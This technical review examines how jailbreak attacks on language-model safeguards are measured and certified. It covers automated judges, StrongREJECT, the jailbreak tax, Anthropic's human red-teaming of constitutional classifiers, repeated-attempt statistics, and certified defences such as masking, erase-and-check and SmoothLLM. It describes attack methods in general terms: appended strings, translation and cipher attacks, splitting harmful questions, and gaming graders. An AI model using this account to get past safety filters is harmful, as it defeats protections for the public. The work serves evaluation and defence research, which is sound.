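Schwinn and colleagues similarly recommend testing specific harms separately. They point out that some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it. A combined score then reflects both weak defences and different design choices.

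One could also argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than classification errors, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context, while a classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms and that an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless ones.

They stress, in discussing how to solve the problem, that researchers could calculate how to change an image to increase a classifier's error but have no comparably good method for text. The best attacks therefore came from people, and defenders couldn't automatically search for the worst cases and train against them. This part of the argument is weaker now, because in tests by Jian and colleagues a language model rewrote harmful posts without human help and usually got them past large moderation models. Nobody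 compared the model with expert attackers, so it may not find the worst cases, but defenders can now generate fluent attacks in bulk.

They also distinguish stopping typical attacks from withstanding the worst one, and doubt that there has been much progress on the latter. Cunningham and colleagues' results support the distinction. Participants spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. Paid participants had failed in the same way against an intermediate version, but experts outside the payment scheme then found universal jailbreaks for it (ones that work on most of the questions). Finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

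The claim about evaluation holds up best, partly because successful attacks can be so rare that even a clear definition of success and hundreds of thousands of attempts may not show which of two defences is better. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at least half as well as an undefended model, as scored by a rubric. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the single classifier that replaced them. The rate per query fell by about half, but at the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four vulnerabilities. If each query had the same small chance of finding one, two or fewer would turn up by luck about a fifth of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models.

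## Measuring attack success without a similarity score

An attack success rate can depend on three things: how similar the new input is to the starting input, how well the output matches what the attacker wanted, and how much harm the output does or makes possible. A jailbreak may produce exactly the answer the attacker wanted even if it looks nothing like the original request, and may produce a useless answer even if it is a near-copy. An answer can also match the request perfectly and do no harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that one of the 160 "harmful" requests in a published list asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

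Suppose a researcher rewrites harmful requests and makes 100 attempts against a chatbot with a filter. Sixty attempts get past the filter. Forty of those produce harmful answers, and 25 of those answers serve the goal of the original request. Only 18 of the 60 inputs that got past the filter score above the similarity threshold.

| Condition for success | Success rate | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
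| The input passes the filter and stays similar to the original | 18% | Someone who must get one particular text through, such as a person reposting a banned message |
| The answer is harmful | 40% | Someone who will accept any harm, such as a person who wants an embarrassing screenshot |
| The answer is harmful and serves the original goal | 25% | Someone who wants help with one particular task |

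The 18% is a poor measure for a chatbot because it doesn't account for the answers. Of the 60 inputs that passed the filter, 20 led to harmless answers. All 18 similar inputs could be among those 20, in which case none of them led to a harmful answer. Even if all 18 were among the 25 that served the attacker's goal, a researcher who required similarity would miss the other seven. The 60% pass rate is useful to the engineer who maintains the filter, but it doesn't measure what any attacker gained.

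### Adversarial gain

A similarity threshold accepts or rejects each attack outright. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, proposed a graded alternative based on control theory. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and f the model, then, leaving out the step that turns texts into numbers,

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′),

where D_in is the distance between the inputs and D_out is the distance between the outputs. An attacker may change the input as much as they like, but a large change earns a high score only if the output changes even more.

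In one example, an attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a review that ranked a film among an actor's best work, and a classifier's label switched from positive to negative. The gain was 1.34, compared with an average of 0.85 for pairs of ordinary reviews. Henderson and colleagues give the model "some leeway" here, concluding that it was less likely to be wrong because the added words may have changed the review's meaning.

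The same leeway can lead researchers to undercount misuse. Suppose two jailbreaks turn the same refusal into the same dangerous answer, so that D_out is 0.9 for both. One barely changes the original request (D_in = 0.1) and has a gain of 9. The other is fluent but completely rewords the request (D_in = 0.6) and has a gain of 1.5. Both give the attacker the same help, but the fluent jailbreak's gain is only a sixth as large. Researchers might not count it at all if they ignored attacks whose gain was close to that of ordinary inputs.

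For inputs that an attacker writes from scratch, Henderson and colleagues suggest measuring the distance from the nearest known examples. Dividing by that distance would lower the score most for a jailbreak unlike any seen before, which is probably the kind a defender most needs to know about. The numerator is also flawed because it measures only how far the output moved, so an attack that made a chatbot replace its refusal with a harmless poem could score highly.

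Henderson and colleagues designed the measure for tasks such as summarising, which often have no agreed correct output. They say researchers can also use ordinary accuracy when they know the correct answer, as with malware. For a content safeguard, a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input, so there is no reason to divide by distance.

### Whether the answer is useful

Many early jailbreak studies used no similarity score and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent.

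They built a benchmark called StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden requests and an automatic judge. The judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The wording of the jailbreak doesn't affect the score, because the judge compares the answer with what the attacker originally wanted to know.

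To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 answers and treated the median rating as correct. The next table compares several automatic judges with those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the people rank the jailbreak methods in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
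|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The search for refusal phrases tended to rank worse attacks above better ones. StrongREJECT did far better, but partly because most of the answers were easy to judge. The published averages imply that people gave about three-quarters of the answers a 0. On the rest, the rubric's average error was 0.196, large enough to hide the difference between a fairly useful answer and a very useful one.

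A specific and convincing answer can also be wrong. Few people can check instructions for building a weapon, and someone who needs a chatbot's help to build one probably can't. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on biology or mathematics, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and graded the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusal training.

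They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusal training.

Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The largest tax, or relative loss of accuracy, was 92%, on mathematics. On school mathematics problems, the middle-sized Llama model originally got 93.9% right, and one jailbreak imposed a tax of 91%, which left about 8% right. Other methods barely reduced accuracy. One countermanded the instruction to refuse and left accuracy unchanged, so the refusal instruction itself had not made the model less accurate. Two jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

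Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced the model's accuracy, so researchers need to measure both. Suppose one attack gets answers to 95% of questions and 10% of those answers are right, while another gets answers to 30% and 90% of those are right. The first looks about three times as successful by answer rate, but it yields correct answers to 9.5% of the questions, compared with 27% for the second.

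Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with newer Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions and kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. One automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers most of the time with almost no loss of accuracy.

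Differences in the kinds of attack tested may explain some of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models were better at decoding. Some of the attacks that degraded answers most in the 2025 study had another language model rewrite the prompt, and a stronger model can't recover a detail lost in the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make dangerous answers worse. The loss in answer quality may still be substantial on longer tasks, since it averaged 40% in a preliminary test where the model had to act as an agent.

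### How far to trust the judge

The choice of judge can change which attack appears strongest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests for each. An attack that translated requests into less widely used languages ranked first when success was judged by a search for refusal phrases, with 144 successes in 150 cases. It ranked last, with 4 successes, when the judge was a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

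Treating some judges as strict and others as lenient can't correct for this, because which judge is stricter depends on the attack. A trained classifier counted 94 successes for the translation attack, far more than the StrongREJECT-style judge did. For an attack based on fictional scenes, the classifier counted none and the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 56.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 730 human-labelled answers from two collections. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second. Its designers had created the first collection, which might have favoured it, but not the second. StrongREJECT's rubric came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

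A judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second collection, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks really were. The published figures imply that it marked about 85 of the 330 answers as successes, was right about 55 of them and missed another 18. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because its false successes and its misses largely cancelled out.

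*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, reports that judges often did little better than chance when the attack, the model or the type of harm differed from those used to validate the judges. Mu's figures are therefore better evidence about which designs work well than about how accurate a judge will be on a new attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues work out how a judge's errors affect the reported rate. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and u the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

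t × α + u × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers. But the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false positives than false negatives on the first chatbot's answers and the reverse on the second's.

False positives matter more as safeguards improve. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 4% of failures, about the lowest false-positive rate in Mu's comparison. If 1% of attacks really succeed, the reported rate will be

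0.90 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 0.049,

or about 5%, and roughly four in five of the reported successes will be false. When a safeguard is strong, someone needs to read the supposed successes before anyone relies on the rate.

### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers let people write any input they liked and graded how much useful detail they obtained. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on ten fixed questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

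The researchers first put the ten questions to a model with no safeguards and used its answers to list the points a detailed answer would contain. Another model then checked how many of those points appeared in each answer participants submitted. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, and none matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

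The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some replaced a dangerous question with an innocent-sounding one about a related process, and the technical details in the answer earned points anyway. Others obtained answers so long that they covered many points.

Here a change in meaning did produce false successes, but the team could catch them without a similarity score. In later automated tests, they had a model check whether the answer addressed the original harmful question. This check catches cases where a harmless question has replaced the harmful one, and it still lets the attacker choose any wording.

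The version that people attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a public product. A revised version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a collection of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But people had not spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the best evidence of robustness comes from the earlier one.

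Cunningham and colleagues measured both on the same system a year later. They again used human attackers and graded detail, and compared four designs.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
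| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one if needed | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computation. Its first check reuses calculations the chatbot already makes while writing its answer, and it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Comparing the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published in 2025 overstates the improvement, because the team's own version of the older pair refused 0.073% of requests. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be somewhat lower than 0.05%.

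The counts are again too small to distinguish the final system from the one before it, because at the earlier system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time. Search time may be a better measure of the effort an attack would take a real person. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. The four attacks that worked on all the questions against the older pair took an average of 27 hours, according to the participants' reports.

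### Attackers who keep trying

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can try many times. By the formula for the test set attack, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

Comparisons between attacks mean little unless each gets the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The paper used the best of 392 answers per request for the new method, but allowed the older method only one answer. In an experiment of their own, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set unusually high. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a slightly different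 judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable when someone repeatedly sends the same request to a model that answers partly at random, but applying the formula to an average over many different requests can be badly misleading. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of single attempts. If all requests are equally hard, 100 tries at each will succeed at least once for 63% of them. But if one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, 100 tries at each will still succeed for only 1%.

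*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by treating each request's chance of success as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Researchers can fit the curve to a few attempts at each request and then predict the result of many attempts. For example, if the chance of success averages 1% but varies widely between requests (beta parameters 0.1 and 9.9), about 22% of requests will have at least one success in 100 attempts.

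The spread of success rates across requests can change even when the average doesn't. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the Llama 2 models' answers more random, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% across most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose. Some requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working on each attempt, a change that a test based on single attempts would not have detected.

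Real attackers also learn from failed attempts and may lose their accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a way to account for bans without constantly interrupting the test. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time an attacker would lose to a ban, measured in a separate experiment, to their recorded time. This estimates the effort an attack takes, which a success rate per query doesn't measure.

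Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 4% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless answers will produce at least one false success 98% of the time. In the repeated-request experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the search for refusal phrases found at least one success for each of the 50 requests, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found one for half.

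A task with many steps has the opposite effect. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step task would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation again assumes independence, which now understates the attacker's chances, because a jailbreak that works at one step may well work at the next. An attacker can also retry the steps that fail.

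### What to report

A report on the invented test should state that 40 answers were harmful and that 25 served the attacker's goal. It should also state who or what judged the answers, and how often the judge counted failures as successes or missed real successes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately for the classifiers it compares. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend also breaking the errors down by model and by attack, since a judge may be reliable on one model or attack but not on another.

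The report should also explain what the 100 attempts were, because 25 successes could mean that the attacker reached 25 of 100 goals with one try each, or reached a single goal 25 times in 100 tries. The most informative result is a curve showing the share of goals reached as attempts increase, next to the same curve for plain requests with no jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting both curves, because otherwise readers can't tell how much of the success came from the attack rather than from repeated tries.

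A report of attack results should include the effort and resources each attack took. An attack that needs 30 hours of expert work and several banned accounts is a different threat from one that anyone can copy in a minute, even if both end with the same answer. The report should also give the extra computation the safeguard requires and the share of ordinary requests it wrongly refuses. Researchers should measure both on the version and settings that the attackers faced.

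## Certificates that cover a neighbourhood of one input

A test can only report on the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate is a proof about every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has thought of. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, give the usual definition. For a classifier f, a starting input x and a set N(x) of inputs around it, a certificate guarantees that

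f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

The set usually contains every input within r changes of x, and the largest r for which the proof works is the certified radius. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's decision is the same across the set. Its definition doesn't include the correct label, so if the classifier gets x wrong, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for x's neighbours.

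### Synonyms and small edits

Early certificates for text adopted the meaning-preservation rule. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word in a film review a list of permitted replacements, chosen so that the new review would probably keep its label. The median review had 10^31 permitted versions, far too many to check one by one. So for each number inside the network, they calculated the lowest and highest values that any combination of replacements could produce, and carried these ranges layer by layer to the output. If even the worst possible output gives the right label, no combination of replacements can change it. Models trained to keep the ranges narrow got 75% of reviews right under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary models.

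*SAFER* (2020) instead used randomized smoothing, which here means classifying many copies of a text with words randomly replaced by synonyms and taking a vote. It certified 87.35% of film reviews with BERT, which the earlier technique could not handle. Researchers are still improving synonym certificates. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies the same kind of set, in which every word is either the original or one from its synonym list.

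Such a certificate tracks meaning only as well as the synonym list behind it. In the attack that Chiang and Lee examined, the thesaurus mostly supplied synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so a certificate based on that thesaurus would cover many texts whose meaning had changed. It would also leave out most real paraphrases, because people who reword a sentence usually reorder it or change its length.

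*RS-Del* covers changes of length. Its radius is an edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, and its main application is detecting malware. The method deletes each byte of a file with probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times. Suppose an attacker makes r edits. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove every trace of them, and the altered file leaves the same remainder as the original would have. If a share μ of the copies voted for the winning class before the edits, at least

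μ − 1 + p^r

will vote for it afterwards. With two classes, the decision is safe as long as this is at least one half. For p = 0.995 and a unanimous vote, r can be as high as 138 bytes. On a test set of Windows programs, the detector gave the correct answer with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes for 91% of files.

A radius of 128 bytes around a 10-kilobyte file covers more than 10^606 other files, but the median certified radius was only about 0.06% of the file's length. When the team ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, four produced files well outside the distance the method could certify.

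*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) later applied random deletion to words. Its tests included spam and unreliable news because attackers have a reason to target those filters. The median certified radius was 2 words for film reviews, 6 for spam and 8 for satirical news articles, which averaged 385 words. The method reduced accuracy on spam only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but it needed 5,000 runs of the classifier for each text.

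### Voting on masked copies

Masking gives a certificate that is easy to derive in full. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the method for images, where it hides most of the pixels, and others have applied it to words. Given a text of N words, the method keeps k of them at random, masks the rest and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and takes a vote over the results.

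Now suppose an attacker replaces r of the N words. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the kept words, and C(N − r, k) of them avoid every replaced word, so a random copy misses all the changes with probability

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

If a copy misses all the changes, it is identical to the copy that the original text would have given, and the classifier gives it the same label. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − ρ, can vote differently. At worst, all of them move from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner then loses 1 − ρ of the vote and the runner-up gains 1 − ρ. If their original shares were p_A and p_B, the decision is safe when

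p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

The next table applies this to a 20-word message when each copy keeps five words.

| Words replaced | Chance that a copy misses them all (ρ) | Gap needed between the top two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.895 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 1.202 |

A gap of 0.895 is a demanding requirement. With two classes, it means that about 95% of the copies have to agree. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify three replacements, because the gap can never exceed 1. (In practice nobody runs the classifier on every possible copy. Researchers estimate the shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence.)

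ρ must therefore be greater than one half, which severely limits the radius. If each copy keeps 10% of the words, the method can certify at most six replacements, whether the text has 100 words or 1,000. Keeping fewer words raises the limit but gives the classifier less to read. Even if each copy keeps only one word, ρ is 1 − r/N, so masking can never certify a text against someone who replaces half or more of its words.

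*MaskPure* (2024) gives figures for this trade-off on short news items. RanMASK, an earlier masking method, had a median radius of five words and an accuracy of 91.1% when it hid 90% of the words, compared with an accuracy of 96.2% when it hid 40%. Having a language model fill in the gaps before classifying each copy can recover some accuracy, as in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023). *RobustMask* (2025) uses masking to protect search rankings, based on the same idea that a copy containing few of the attacker's words is unlikely to mislead the model.

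The masking certificate also requires every other word to stay in its place. Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions.

### A threshold that certifies too much

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply masking to language models. They leave the system's own instructions intact, hide part of the user's text, and train the model to recognise harmful requests from the words that remain. Their main theorem states that the decision is safe when

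p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ.

This threshold differs from the one derived above and is wrong. For the 20-word message with two replacements, it comes to −0.105, so the theorem would certify the decision even if the vote were tied. The theorem's proof ends with the correct threshold, 2(1 − ρ), and a later proposition in the paper uses an approximation of it.

The error matters because the method's recommended setting keeps 70% of the user's words in each copy, so a single replaced word appears in 70% of the copies. If the votes from all those copies change, the decision changes, so the correct threshold certifies no replacements. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at this setting. Even the faulty threshold can't explain that figure, since it would allow at most seven replacements with the 100,000 copies they sampled. When the method keeps only 10% of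 the words, they report a median radius of 28, where the correct limit is six.

None of this affects their measurements of actual attacks. They report that the method cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' appended strings from 84.2% to 1.2%, and it may well be a useful defence. But that result is evidence only about the attacks they ran, and the certified radii should not count as guarantees.

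### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) drops part of the old assumption by allowing long, obvious additions, possibly longer than the request. It still assumes a starting input, a harmful request P that remains word for word inside whatever the attacker submits.

The erase-and-check procedure uses a filter h that returns 1 for text it classifies as harmful and 0 for any other text. In the simplest case, the attacker appends a string s of at most d tokens. The procedure runs the filter on the whole input, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter after each removal, until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure flags the input.

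One of those versions is P itself, because at some point the procedure has removed exactly s. So if h(P) = 1, the procedure must flag P + s, whatever s contains. Write E for the procedure's decision. Over any collection of harmful requests,

average of E(P + s) ≥ average of h(P), for every s of at most d tokens.

To find the certified detection rate, researchers don't need to run any attacks. They only need to run the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to act as the filter, and it flagged 92% of a list of 520. Erase-and-check therefore detects at least 92% of them on average, even with the worst possible string attached. A much smaller model, trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the other 120. (With no misses in 120, the true miss rate on similar requests could still be about 2.5%.)

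Each extra check adds another chance of flagging a harmless request. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version still passed 97% of 520 harmless requests, but ChatGPT wrote those requests, and real users' messages are probably messier.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. The table shows how many versions of a 100-token input the filter has to check.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
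|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 single tokens scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 single tokens scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10^20 |

Covering two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens would take over a million checks. Kumar and colleagues timed the smaller model on one graphics processor. It took 0.32 seconds per request to cover two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way, but an attacker who learned that a company checked only the ends of messages would have good reason to try one.

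### SmoothLLM and its successors

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that changing a few characters in an appended string usually stops it from working. The method makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

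The guarantee depends on an assumption called k-instability, where k now counts characters. The attacker's prompt consists of a harmful request followed by a string S. The string is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that one randomly altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. With n copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

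the sum, from t = ⌈n/2⌉ to n, of C(n, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(n−t).

A tie counts as a success for the defence. If a single altered copy has a probability α of stopping the jailbreak, a vote over ten copies raises that probability to 0.994 when α is 0.8, but lowers it to 0.033 when α is 0.2. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only if the random changes usually stop the attack.

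If S is k-unstable, α is the probability that the random changes hit it at least k times. Suppose the prompt has m characters, S has m_S of them, and the defence changes M. Ignoring the small chance that a new character happens to match the old one,

α = the sum, over i ≥ k, of C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

(Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), apparently by mistake.) α is about 0.98 for a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character string, with 24 characters changed and k = 6.

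Real strings do not fail so neatly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed different numbers of characters and found that the success rate declined gradually. For one attack on a small Llama 2 model, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376j) + 0.013,

where j is the number of changed characters. On this curve the attack still works 1.3% of the time however many characters change. They therefore replaced k-instability with a weaker assumption, which they call (k, ε)-instability: once at least k characters have changed, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. The lower bound on α then shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε.

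In their example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of attacks, so it sets ε at 0.05. The attack success rate on the curve is 5.8% after five changes and 4.4% after six, so k is 6. With the prompt lengths above, α is at least 0.93, and a vote of ten copies succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

This assumption is more realistic, but it makes the result less of a certificate. ε comes from measurements of one attack on one model, so the result applies to strings that behave like the measured ones. A proof about every string of a given length would need to rule out unusually sturdy strings, which an average can't do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with seven billion parameters and assumed that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

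Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. After the random changes, their system corrects the spelling, translates, summarises or paraphrases each copy, so that the model reads something close to normal language. They show that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this requires α to be at least 0.887. The paper calls the bound tight, but the exact formula from SmoothLLM shows that about 0.70 is enough. With five copies, the condition requires α to exceed 1, which is impossible, even though a vote of five can work well.

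The theorem also does not determine how large α is for any particular prompt. Lin and colleagues assume, without proof, that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, where q is the percentage of the prompt that the system disrupts. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant normally limits how fast a quantity can change, whereas here L is the minimum rate at which refusals increase with q.

### When the attacker writes a new request

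Correct theorems remain true even if attackers can submit anything. But a misuse attacker can replace P with P′, a fluent request that has the same purpose but shares few words with P. P′ is a new starting input, outside the neighbourhood that the certificate for P covers.

An engineer could also run the masking method on P′, but the new certificate would protect whatever decision the classifier makes about P′. If most of the masked copies look harmless, the system allows the request and may also certify that small edits won't get it blocked. An attacker who finds one such request then has a neighbourhood of working variants. This seems a real danger with fluent jailbreaks, which can spread their purpose so thinly over a long message that a copy keeping one word in ten may contain little sign of it.

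For erase-and-check, the inequality becomes E(P′ + s) ≥ h(P′). If the filter misses P′, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality holds trivially. The procedure may still flag one of the shortened versions, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

The same applies to the 92%, which describes a particular list of blunt requests. If the filter flags 92% of that list but only 60% of the requests that people write after a first refusal, the certified detection rate for those later requests is 60%. Erase-and-check inherits its filter's accuracy on the requests that people actually send, which the theorem does not establish. An attacker may not even need to write anything new, because with a miss rate of 8%, the test set attack on the original list could need as few as 12.5 tries on average.

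The theorem guarantees that no appended string up to the stated length can push detection below the filter's rate on plain requests. This is useful because appended strings are easy to generate automatically and to copy, and one string can work for many requests. A company that uses erase-and-check has dealt with short strings of this kind and can concentrate on making the filter better at recognising reworded harmful requests.

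SmoothLLM's guarantee depends even more on the form of the attack, because a fluent jailbreak has no separate string S. Treating the whole prompt as S would mean that k-instability holds only if the request fails after a certain number of misspellings. But capable language models, like people, can read badly misspelled requests. Random changes are therefore likely to protect a model less if it copes well with typing errors, and if α falls below one half, the vote reduces the protection further.

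Robey and colleagues' own results support this. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of the appended strings to below 1%. Against PAIR, an automated attack that writes ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found PAIR more robust than the appended strings, and say it would need a larger k for the same ε.

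In disrupt-and-rectify, the repair step paraphrases or summarises the damaged copy of a request. If the request is fluent, this might strip out a cover story and expose the harmful purpose, or it might restore a clear version of what the attacker wrote. The theorem accounts for both cases only through α, so the guarantee is uninformative for fluent requests until someone measures α on them.

Some attackers do stay close to a starting input, such as those who copy a published string or repost a banned text with a few words altered. Huang and colleagues make a similar case for malware in *RS-Del*, where automated tools alter a working program piece by piece and each further edit takes the attacker time. A certified radius is a useful measure against such attackers, provided it is larger than the changes they are willing to make.

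### A radius that crosses the boundary of harm

A larger certified radius can force a safeguard to make mistakes, even though it looks like a better guarantee. Replacing "birthday" with "threatening" turns the harmless request "Write a birthday message for my sister" into a request for a threat. A filter that allows the first request with a certified radius of one word must also allow the second.

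To state this generally, let y(x) be the correct label of a text x, and let d*(x) be the smallest number of changes that gives it a different correct label. Suppose a classifier labels x correctly and its certified radius is at least d*(x). Then the certified set contains some x′ for which

f(x′) = f(x) = y(x) ≠ y(x′).

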